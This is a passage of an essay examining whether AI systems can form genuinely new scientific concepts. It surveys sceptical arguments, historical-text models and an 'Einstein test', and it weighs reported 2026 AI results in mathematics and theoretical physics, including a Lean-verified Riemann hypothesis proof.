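Some small experiments bear on the modest version. Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019), in *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, presented a very simple agent that inferred that its environment contained variables it couldn't observe, and used them to deal with new experiences. In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues came closer to Lerchner's own example. They trained a neural network on thirty years of data about the motions of the sun, planets and large moons, and a second program then extracted a formula for the force between them. The formula matched Newton's law of gravitation, and the system also inferred the masses. But the researchers had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion, so the network already included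 a force and only had to learn how it varied. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on orbits without building in these laws. It predicted the paths well but failed to apply Newton's mechanics to related problems. In the two orbit experiments, the machine found the right law only when people had specified what kind of quantity to look for.

### Einstein without an error to correct

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, tries to identify the missing step more exactly. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, which applies a rule to a case, induction, which finds a rule in many cases, and abduction, which invents an explanation for a surprising result. He accepts that models are good at the first two. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models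 might*, he also accepts that they can do the ordinary kind of abduction, in which a doctor matches symptoms to a known disease. But he thinks they can't invent an explanation for which no words exist yet.

His example is general relativity. In 1907 Newton's theory of gravity had almost no errors to correct. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all materials fall at the same rate. The one known discrepancy was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Machine learning works by reducing error, and replacing the theory would have done little to reduce the error of a system trained to predict these data. The system might have just added Vulcan. Einstein instead imagined that a man falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent.

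Zahavy concedes that current models could do much of the rest of the work. Given Einstein's assumptions, he says, a model could plausibly derive general relativity. It might also have caught the mistake Einstein and Marcel Grossmann made when they rejected nearly correct equations, which set them back two years. It could even notice that Maxwell's constant speed of light contradicts Newton's absolute time, much as it finds a bug in a program.

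The last concession weakens Zahavy's argument. He says that Einstein's search for a new theory of gravity began with a conflict between theories, not with bad data. But a contradiction is also an error signal, and developers could train a system to look for contradictions. Zahavy replies that finding a contradiction doesn't tell anyone which assumption to change. This is true, but choosing the assumption is a much smaller step than the whole of scientific invention. Some of his evidence is also out of date, such as the 2024 studies in which models struggled with basic arithmetic.

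He suggests giving AI systems a simulated world to act in, where they could, for example, cut a lift's cable and see what happens to the objects inside. He limits this proposal to the physical sciences, since mathematics does not study physical objects. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, makes a broader objection. He thinks that language models lack the internal model of the world needed even for everyday physical reasoning, and in September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still considered them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Neither a simulated world nor an internal world model is certain to produce new physics. A simulator trained on ordinary video would learn ordinary physics, so an agent inside it might only rediscover what people already know.

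François Chollet's objection is about how efficiently machines learn. Each puzzle in his ARC-AGI test shows a system two to five examples of a hidden rule, which is too few for induction, so Zahavy regards solving one as real abduction. Models have improved at these tests very quickly. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the first version. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar games, the best score on the foundation's standard set-up rose from about 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September. But people wrote the rules of these puzzles, so a system that works one out has found a rule that is new to it but that people already knew.

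### Whether people do more than recombine

All of these arguments assume that people do more than rearrange what they already know, which isn't obvious. Melanie Mitchell's *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) said that the AI of the time almost entirely lacked humanlike concepts, but she also holds that most human concepts can be extended by analogy. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) cites Brian Arthur's view that new technology is largely a recombination of existing parts, guided by human purposes. Darwin's theory of natural selection also looks like a recombination, since it combined animal breeders' practices with Thomas Malthus's argument about overpopulation. *Beyond Fixed Representations* also cites Immanuel Kant, for whom concepts are rules that make experience possible. On that view, a new concept lets people think things they couldn't think before.

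Special relativity doesn't fit either description well. The equations for how time changes with motion existed before Einstein's 1905 paper, but Henri Poincaré had called the altered time "fictitious", while Einstein said it was simply time. Einstein's main step was to give up the assumption that time is the same for all observers, and he added no new ingredient.

Huxiu's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that AI could not take this step because it judges what is reasonable by the old texts and would keep looking for a solution within the old framework. Zahavy, also a sceptic, thinks current systems could in principle find a faulty assumption by trying out different subsets of the axioms. Ten assumptions have only 1,024 subsets. Listing the assumptions is often harder, since people don't notice the ones they all share. But absolute time is a poor example of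 a hidden assumption. Newton stated it explicitly in 1687, Ernst Mach attacked it in 1883, and Poincaré questioned whether distant events can be simultaneous in 1898, so all three discussions could be in the training data of a model limited to texts from before 1901.

Huxiu's better point is that a model could produce hundreds of strange hypotheses without being able to tell which one deserved years of work.

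### Move 37 and a million copies

Search and reinforcement learning can take a system beyond its training data. DeepMind's AlphaGo started by imitating human games, then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in their second game was one it estimated a human player had about a 1-in-10,000 chance of choosing. Wolf considers the move a straight-A answer to a question posed by the rules of Go, and thinks the equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be inventing Go.

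AlphaZero is a harder case for the sceptics, because it learned without any human games. According to *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues found concepts in its chess play that were new to people, and taught them to four top grandmasters. AlphaZero couldn't have taken these useful concepts from human text, which is strong evidence against the idea that computation can never form new ones. Sceptics can reply that people had already reduced the game to 64 squares and a clear definition of winning.

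AlphaEvolve, a more recent Google DeepMind system, searches for better computer programs. A language model proposes changes, an automatic test scores them, and the next round starts from the best versions. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices, but it also needs people to define how the programs are scored. Physics World raises the possibility of extending this kind of learning from games and mathematics to physics, where the rewards would presumably have to come from slow experiments.

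Genewein and colleagues suggest large groups of AI systems as a way round the barrier. Whether a group would produce new concepts depends on whether the barrier makes them unlikely or impossible. Suppose a model has one chance in a million of proposing the idea that a field needs. A million independent attempts would have a 63% chance of producing it at least once, though somebody would still have to pick it out from the others. But if Lerchner is right that computation alone can't form such an idea, the chance is zero for any number of copies. A group could still be superhuman at work that needs no new concepts. Genewein and colleagues accept that overcoming the barrier may require a different kind of AI, which learns by interacting with the world.

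### Models trained on old texts

To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian scientific knowledge. They think it highly improbable that it could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics. This is surely right, but people couldn't have done it in one step either. They took more than two centuries and needed calculus, better telescopes and experiments with electricity, so a fairer test would ask the model for a single advance.

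Demis Hassabis proposed an "Einstein test" at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026). The test is to train an AI on everything people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said current systems don't generate hypotheses of this calibre and AGI was five to eight years away. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he has since shortened this forecast to two to three years but still proposes the test.

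NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports Elon Musk's objection that the Einstein test defines superintelligence, not AGI, because Einstein was an extreme exception. This is a good objection if AGI is defined by the abilities of a typical person. But Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that Hassabis defines AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities, which includes Einstein's.

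The 1911 cutoff is a bigger problem, because text up to that year would include the jump that Zahavy thinks language models can't make. Einstein had his thought about the falling man in 1907 and soon published the principle he drew from it, and in 1911 he published a paper on how gravity bends light. The model would be left mostly with work that Zahavy thinks language models could do. A test of the jump would need text that stops before 1907, or before 1905 for special relativity. The version that Huxiu discusses avoids this problem, because its text stops in 1901 and the model has to come up with special relativity.

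Several groups have built models from old texts. The largest that its makers know of is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, according to *Introducing talkie*. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 58 times as much text. The History LLMs, a family of 4-billion-parameter models, were trained on 80 billion tokens of text up to 1913, according to AI Paper Delta's *History LLMs*. Willison notes that talkie's makers want to find out whether such models can invent things from after their cutoff, and that they quote Hassabis's question about general relativity. Talkie can't be used to test this because its training text already contains the theory. Researchers could instead ask it for ideas from the 1930s, such as Alan Turing's universal computing machine.

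The main technical problem is leakage, when later knowledge gets into the training text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested TypewriterLM and other historical models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models generally assigned lower probability to events after their cutoff, as expected, but the researchers didn't consider this enough to rule out leaks, so they also asked the models about each event. A correct answer about a later event suggests a leak. A wrong answer is evidence against one only if the model can recall earlier events, because a model that can recall almost nothing would also answer wrongly.

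Leaks are hard to avoid because old works come with new introductions, notes and corrections. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, mentions another model that was supposed to contain only text from before 1424, but whose author later found 18th-century editing in 19% of the documents. For the Einstein test, one modern preface to an old physics book could reveal the answer. Testers can also reveal it through their questions, since asking a model whether gravity might be a property of space supplies the most important idea.

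These measurements test whether a model's knowledge stops at its cutoff date, not whether it can invent anything. According to Spektrum's *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens*, researchers are also examining whether historical models can retrace groundbreaking discoveries. A failure by talkie or a smaller model would be weak evidence that present systems cannot form new concepts, since models of that size trained on modern text don't do original physics either.

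### What would refute the view

The clearest refutation would come from a model trained only on text written before 1905 that proposed giving up absolute time to reconcile Newton's mechanics with Maxwell's electromagnetism. The testers would need to search the training text for leaks, ask only for problems in physics and possible solutions, and fix the number of attempts in advance. The model would also have to choose its own best answer, because any physicist today would recognize relativity among a thousand hypotheses. If it succeeded, that would show that present methods can produce at least one major conceptual invention. A failure would show much less, because the training text or the model might have been too small.

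Some of the sceptics would probably accept a test like this. Wolf suggests one in which a model has to start asking the right questions about a recent discovery it hasn't seen. Zahavy doesn't propose an experiment, but he calls language models "structurally incapable" of the jump, so success by a model trained only on text would contradict him. Genewein and colleagues treat the barrier as an open question. Lerchner's philosophical argument is harder to test, because he could say that the old texts already contained the human experience the model needed. A system that formed a new and useful concept from raw sensor data would be better evidence against him.

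Mathematics could provide evidence without a historical model. In 2025 Wolf predicted that AI would soon find a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said this would not count as a paradigm shift. He would be more impressed by a connection between unrelated fields that opened a new area of research. By that standard, the new idea credited to Claude in the Riemann proof would count only if it led to a new area.

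## What AI has proved in mathematics, and whether it counts as invention

AI's best-known mathematical results of 2026 all answered questions that people had already posed. They differ in how much the models did alone and in how well people understand the answers.

### Two false conjectures and an old theorem

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had proposed about eighty years earlier. The conjecture is about how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and rearranging the four points into two equilateral triangles that share a side gives five. Erdős thought the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than n, so that it would stay below n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01, once n was large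 enough. Disproving this means finding arrangements, for larger and larger n, in which the number of pairs exceeds n raised to some fixed power above 1.

Understanding AI describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, called it "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far". If Litt was right, AI had not produced an interesting result autonomously before May.

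In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to show that the Jacobian conjecture is false. The conjecture, from 1939, says that if a map made of polynomials has a Jacobian determinant that is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes it. The determinant measures how much a map stretches areas near each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. Anyone with an algebra program can check a counterexample by confirming that its determinant is a nonzero constant and that it sends two different points to the same place.

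Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem, that Claude worked on it during the World Cup final, and that several independent mathematicians have verified the result. Anthropic had already released the model to the public a few weeks before, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

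In August a small team at Anthropic set Claude to work on Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had already proved. Claude wrote a complete proof in Lean in eleven days. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. A group of agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's work, and proved the statements.

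This added no new theorem, so it belongs to none of the three grades of new science, but it removed a practical obstacle, the time that formalization takes. Thomas Hales and his collaborators needed eleven years to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. A lab that can formalize a major proof in days can let its models write arguments too long for any referee to check, because a computer will check them.

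### Which Navier–Stokes problem OpenAI solved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. They are the subject of one of the Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000. The question is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can break down after a finite time, for example because the speed somewhere becomes infinite. Mathematicians call such a breakdown blow-up.

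The institute's official description lists four statements, and a proof of any one would win the prize. In two of them, the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. In the other two, which allow a smooth outside force, blow-up can happen.

In September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a forced version of the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Patel's figure of 88 hours for a Millennium problem presumably refers to this result. A forced blow-up would answer the prize question as written if the force and the starting flow meet the institute's conditions. It would not show whether a fluid can blow up without an external force, which is the more natural question about real fluids.

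On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released forced blow-up results for several related equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They had also used language models. Buckmaster credited the basic idea of the programme to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been working on forced blow-ups for several years. He held back another result because Lean had not yet verified it. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, took this as a sign that mathematicians are changing how they publish.

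An argument about credit followed. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a Navier–Stokes solution that Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. Hardly anybody noticed, because Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

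### Hundreds of papers in one day

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results together, which mathematicians now call "The Drop". Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, reports more than 350 findings, Understanding AI reports 706 significant results, and other press reports give 722 manuscripts. The counts probably differ because a single finding can take more than one manuscript. OpenAI later corrected some of the papers and withdrew others. Many came with Lean proofs. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes downloading all of them and confirming that they were internally consistent, though he says he didn't understand any.

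A long list of successes doesn't show how often the models fail. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved two of a set of 68 open Erdős problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection, or about 3%. That isn't a low rate for open problems, since people had failed to solve any of them.

The most important result of the October release was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis itself is about the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. The points where the function equals zero determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Some of these zeros are at the negative even integers and are easy to find. All the others have a real part between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured that it is always ½.

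If he was right, the usual estimate of the number of primes up to x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The error is 129, and the hypothesis guarantees an error below about 550. A zero with a real part of 0.9 would allow errors of around x^0.9, which is far larger than the square root of x when x is large.

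The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is only that the real parts have an upper bound below 1, but this was still far beyond what people could prove. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told Roberts that for a human "it would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". But when mathematicians examined the proof, they found many familiar ideas. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that it used many things people had toyed with, perhaps without the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together.

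### The Riemann proof

After graduating from Harvard in 2014, Alpöge told CNN Türk that he dreamed of solving the Riemann hypothesis. His timeline of the proof runs from OpenAI's release on 6 October to 16 November. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, he then waited several days because his employer was about to list its shares, and published on 20 November, the day after the listing. He called the timing "horrible" and said a cynical reading of it would be false.

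He put a four-page note on his website with the Lean files, which contain about 17.4 million lines in 175,187 modules. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that the note doesn't specify which version of Claude he used. There was no ordinary paper, only a machine-written English draft of more than 250,000 pages. Reading it full-time at five minutes a page would take about ten years.

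Checking the proof took one day. On 21 November, the Lean Focused Research Organization (the non-profit that develops Lean) and the Mathlib Initiative (which supports Lean's main mathematics library) endorsed a joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities. The statement, quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), certifies that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct".

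Four days later, a team at Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, so the first version's length came mostly from how Claude wrote it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since written guides to both versions for other mathematicians.

Alpöge's claims went further than the joint statement. The table shows how far the checking has reached.

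| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis | Certified on 21 November |
| The same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of relatives of the zeta function | Alpöge's files include a proof, which Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked separately |
| The extended Riemann hypothesis, for a wider family | Alpöge expects a proof "with more time" |

The result in the second row matters because many theorems depend on it. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to be correct only if the generalized hypothesis held for Dirichlet L-functions. The test is now guaranteed to be correct. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats after six digits, the longest possible period for 7, and Emil Artin conjectured in the 1920s that infinitely many primes likewise have the longest possible period. In 1967 Christopher Hooley derived Artin's conjecture from a version of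 the hypothesis for other functions, but Sutherland's check does not cover that version.

### What the checks rule out

The main risk with a formal proof is that the statement it proves doesn't mean what it seems to mean. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that Lean even lets a user redefine the natural numbers, so a statement can look like Fermat's Last Theorem but mean something quite different.

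The best protection against a mistranslated statement is that people wrote it before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians added the zeta function and the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib. The library's maintainers had checked the translation. The formal statement is that if zeta of s is zero and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. It has to exclude 1 because Lean assigns the zeta function a value there, although the function has none. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement.

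Sutherland confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so Claude had not added any unproved assumptions of its own. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checkers also worked on an inert export of the proof. Code hidden in the original files therefore could not interfere with them.

The checker itself could still have a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that Lean has had bugs. But programmers have written its kernel several times in different languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound. Before the certification, James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, had put the chance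 that the proof was correct at 98 or 99%. Most of his remaining doubt was probably about the statement being proved, since he warned that one has to make sure Lean is proving the right thing. Mathematicians would have needed years to become this confident in a conventional proof of this length.

The checks leave open who deserves the credit and whether the argument contains a new idea.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

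Alpöge began from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. It proves a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis that concerns equations over finite number systems. To limit how many solutions such an equation can have, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, in the sense that (x − 3)^5 is zero five times at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros counted this way, so if every solution accounts for at least 50 of them, the equation has at most 20 solutions.

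Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but no one knows how to differentiate a whole number. The new proof instead uses a chain of theta lifts, standard operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift serves roughly the same purpose as one repetition of a zero. The gain grows in proportion to the length of the chain, but part of the loss grows with the square of the length, so the best length balances the two. The proof then bounds a single quantity from above and below. The largest term is the same in both bounds and cancels out, leaving a limit on how irregular the primes can be.

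In his note, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge says he had directed the work towards combining two ideas from a simplified "toy" problem, and had found the right setting for using them in the real one. Those ideas led him and Claude to the chain of lifts. Claude then proposed that, to count primes up to X, the chain should have about √X links. Alpöge writes that this proposal alone will make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that Claude made tens of comparable contributions.

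Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Steven Strogatz of Cornell, who thinks Alpöge clearly had a central role and compares him and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The year's other results give this view some support. Many mathematicians had access to Claude, but Alpöge was also behind the Jacobian counterexample and both sets of fluid results with Buckmaster. However, he may have had better models and more computing power than the others. OpenAI's October release also shows that a model can produce important proofs in bulk without someone like Alpöge working on each one.

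His account is also the only detailed one. In a footnote, he admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, that he relied on a machine-written summary of them, and that his description "might make zero sense". His example is also ambiguous. After giving the length √X, he adds, "And yet, what else could it be?" The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about errors of size √X, so this length may have been the natural guess once somebody had thought of the chain. Anthropic declined to comment and didn't make him available for interviews. A full record of his exchanges with Claude would be much better evidence than a four-page summary.

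Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand. His objection is weaker here because Lean checked the proof in a day, whereas in most years other mathematicians would have had to spend months checking it. Alpöge mainly left them the work of explaining the proof, which he says he also intends to do.

### A human manuscript on the same day

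Conrad had another reason to care about the timing. His former doctoral student Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had been working on the hypothesis for almost twelve years and had written about 940 pages. Masullo didn't use AI, partly because he feared a model might pass on his ideas without crediting him. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford made Masullo's manuscript public.

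Masullo said that his proof was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission". Conrad found it credible, without major gaps, and completely different from Alpöge's approach. But according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*, Vakil later reported that several people had used AI to find possible problems in it. Masullo has to resolve these before other mathematicians can accept the proof. He has no Lean version, so they have to read all of it to check it. If the proof is correct, it will probably explain more about why the hypothesis is true than Claude's first version does, because one person had to keep the whole argument in his head.

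The Clay Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require that a proof be published in a suitable outlet, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. Alpöge hasn't yet written anything that a journal could publish, so the listing doesn't mean the institute doubts the proof. The rules date from a time when nobody could check a long proof in a day.

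### Whether a proof needs to explain anything

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that Alpöge's files don't contain a proof in the full sense. In their view, a proof must be something people can share and follow, and it must give them understanding. They admit that mathematicians' proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, but argue that those proofs explain why a theorem is true, while a Lean file that no one can read only shows that it is.

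Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has spent years promoting Lean, doesn't dispute this last point. McBurnett quotes him as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, often described as the best living mathematician, had argued in the summer that mathematicians should care less about who proves something first and more about digesting proofs. He thinks the most valuable step is when a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof".

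The word "empty" is still too strong. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that over more than a century, mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". These theorems no longer need the "if", whether or not anyone understands Claude's argument. A programmer can use Miller's test for primes, for example, without knowing what a theta lift is. Similarly, in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check almost two thousand cases of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map. Many mathematicians disliked the proof because it explained so little, but they now accept the theorem.

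Under De Toffoli and Duede's definition, whether the files contain a proof also depends on when the question is asked. If Rubinstein's guides let a few hundred specialists follow the argument by next summer, the files would then contain a proof, even though nobody had changed them. Their complaint describes well what mathematicians lacked in November, but it isn't a reason to think that they will always lack it.

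### Whether the proof contains a new idea

How well people understand a result doesn't determine whether AI has invented something, since an obscure argument can be new and a clear one can be routine. The table gives a provisional grade for each result.

| Result in 2026 | What people did | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (May) | Posed the problem | Posed-problem solution |
| Jacobian conjecture (July) | Chose the problem and ran the model | Posed-problem solution |
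| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean (August) | Proved the theorem, then wrote its one-line statement | None, since the theorem was known |
| Forced Navier–Stokes (September) | Posed the problem; others had studied forced blow-ups for years | Posed-problem solution |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis (October) | Posed the problem and had tried many of the ideas | Posed-problem solution |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Posed the problem and steered the search | Posed-problem solution; conceptual invention undecided |

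None is an empirical discovery, and only the last has a serious claim to be a conceptual invention. Keating, who had recognized much in the quasi-Riemann proof, thought at first glance that this one used something completely different. Alpöge calls one of the two ideas from the toy problem "new and shocking", though he doesn't say whether he or Claude had it. Tao told Patel in March that mathematicians prize problems like this one because they are fairly sure a solution needs either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that seemed unrelated.

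But solving such a problem does not prove that the new mathematics exists. People expected it to be necessary because they had failed with the known tools, and a model may be able to use more of those tools at once than any person can. After a first look, Tao wrote that the proof seems to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a large web of conjectures that connects number theory with other fields. Reacting to an AI-made breakdown of the proof, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that "it basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years".

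This suggests recombination on a huge scale, which would satisfy the second half of Tao's description but not the first. It would also fit what Keating said about the earlier proof. If so, Claude's advantage may be that it knows every branch of the subject well, while most number theorists know two or three. That breadth could help it solve many more problems, but it isn't the same as forming a new concept.

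The shorter version makes this easier to judge because specialists can try to identify which steps they would have expected, though they are likely to disagree. Yates compares the proof to AlphaGo's 37th move, which commentators first took for a mistake. Go players could see within a couple of hours how the move had helped AlphaGo's position. Judging a mathematical idea takes longer because it has to prove useful in other problems.

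The work of Évariste Galois shows how long it can take to recognize a new idea in mathematics. By 1831 he had worked out which polynomial equations have solutions that can be written using arithmetic and roots. He was solving an old and precisely posed problem, but his method introduced what mathematicians now call groups. Siméon Denis Poisson, who reviewed the paper for the French Academy of Sciences, couldn't follow it and recommended against publication. It appeared in 1846, fourteen years after Galois died, and groups became a separate subject only around 1870. An expert who judged the paper in its first month would have seen an obscure answer to a known question.

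Chains of theta lifts could have a similar future, or they could turn out to be a trick that works once. Alpöge expects the method to prove the extended Riemann hypothesis too, which would be some evidence that it is more than that. Finding out may take less than forty years, because AI systems can try the method on hundreds of other problems as soon as someone asks. It would be better evidence if mathematicians began studying these chains for their own sake, as they did with groups.

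## Whether success in mathematics carries over to experimental science

Mathematics suits AI unusually well. Many of its questions are already written down, a computer can easily check an answer, and nobody has to grow, build or measure anything. Biology usually lacks all three advantages, and most other sciences lack at least one. If AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would therefore be weak evidence on its own that AI will soon cure diseases. AI's record in physics, chemistry and biology is better evidence, and that record is much more mixed than its record in mathematics.

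### What a cheap check is worth

Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of producing a correct answer, and each attempt costs $1. If a computer can check each attempt for one cent, a correct answer costs $1,010 on average. If each check is a $500 laboratory test, a correct answer from the same model costs $501,000 on average.

Laboratory tests can also give wrong results. Suppose one idea in a thousand is correct, and a test passes every correct idea and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of a thousand ideas, it would pass the correct one and about fifty wrong ones, so a positive result would be right only about 2% of the time. Repeating the test on those that passed would leave the correct idea and two or three wrong ones, if the errors were independent. Lean almost never accepts an incorrect proof, so an AI lab can let a model try a million bad arguments with little risk that it will accept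 one. In biology, a system that produces more hypotheses but not better ones mostly creates work for the people who test them.

### Physics that needs only reasoning

A calculation in theoretical physics has a definite answer and needs no experiment, although physicists usually have no proof checker for it. Early in 2026 Andrew Strominger of Harvard brought OpenAI a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. He chose one that he and his colleagues could state clearly but had failed to solve. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that the public model GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer and an internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. Alex Lupsasca, one of the physicists, who also works for OpenAI, called the result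 the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI.

TheoPhysEval, a test released in October, covers many more problems. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bangalore, and a colleague collected fifty small, unpublished research results so that models couldn't have memorized the answers, according to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026). Each problem would take a leading expert about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average computing cost of less than $3 per correct answer. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the other models named in *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) solved between 21 and 34.

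The physicists initially scored Astra at nearly 90%. When they showed it their own answers to find out where it had gone wrong, it pointed out subtle errors in some of them, which the physicists confirmed. This procedure may slightly inflate its score, because there was less reason to re-examine problems on which the model and the physicist agreed, and both could have been wrong. But even 90% would have been remarkable. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas, who wrote one of the faulty answers, now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it nearly always has comments.

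The problems required known methods. According to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач*, models are still worse at choosing an important problem or knowing when to change direction than at solving a problem with a checkable answer.

Nathaniel Craig, a particle physicist visiting OpenAI, chose his own problem and used Astra for expertise he lacked. Physicists often replace continuous space and time with a grid, or lattice, so that their equations are well defined. This works for electromagnetism and the strong force, but for about fifty years they have had no satisfactory way to include the weak force. Martin Lüscher worked out a simpler case in 1998. According to *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Craig proposed a strategy for extending Lüscher's result, and Astra then led the proof and ran checks in Lean. Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice", quoted in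 VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

AI's success in mathematics seems to carry over well to problems like these, where people have stated a question and reasoning can settle it.

### A proposed quantum theory of gravity

In September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, Altman asked David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, whether a model that solved quantum gravity and could explain its reasoning would count as AGI. Deutsch said he thought it would. The problem of quantum gravity arises because general relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, and when physicists apply the standard methods of quantum mechanics to that theory, they get infinities that they can't remove in the usual way.

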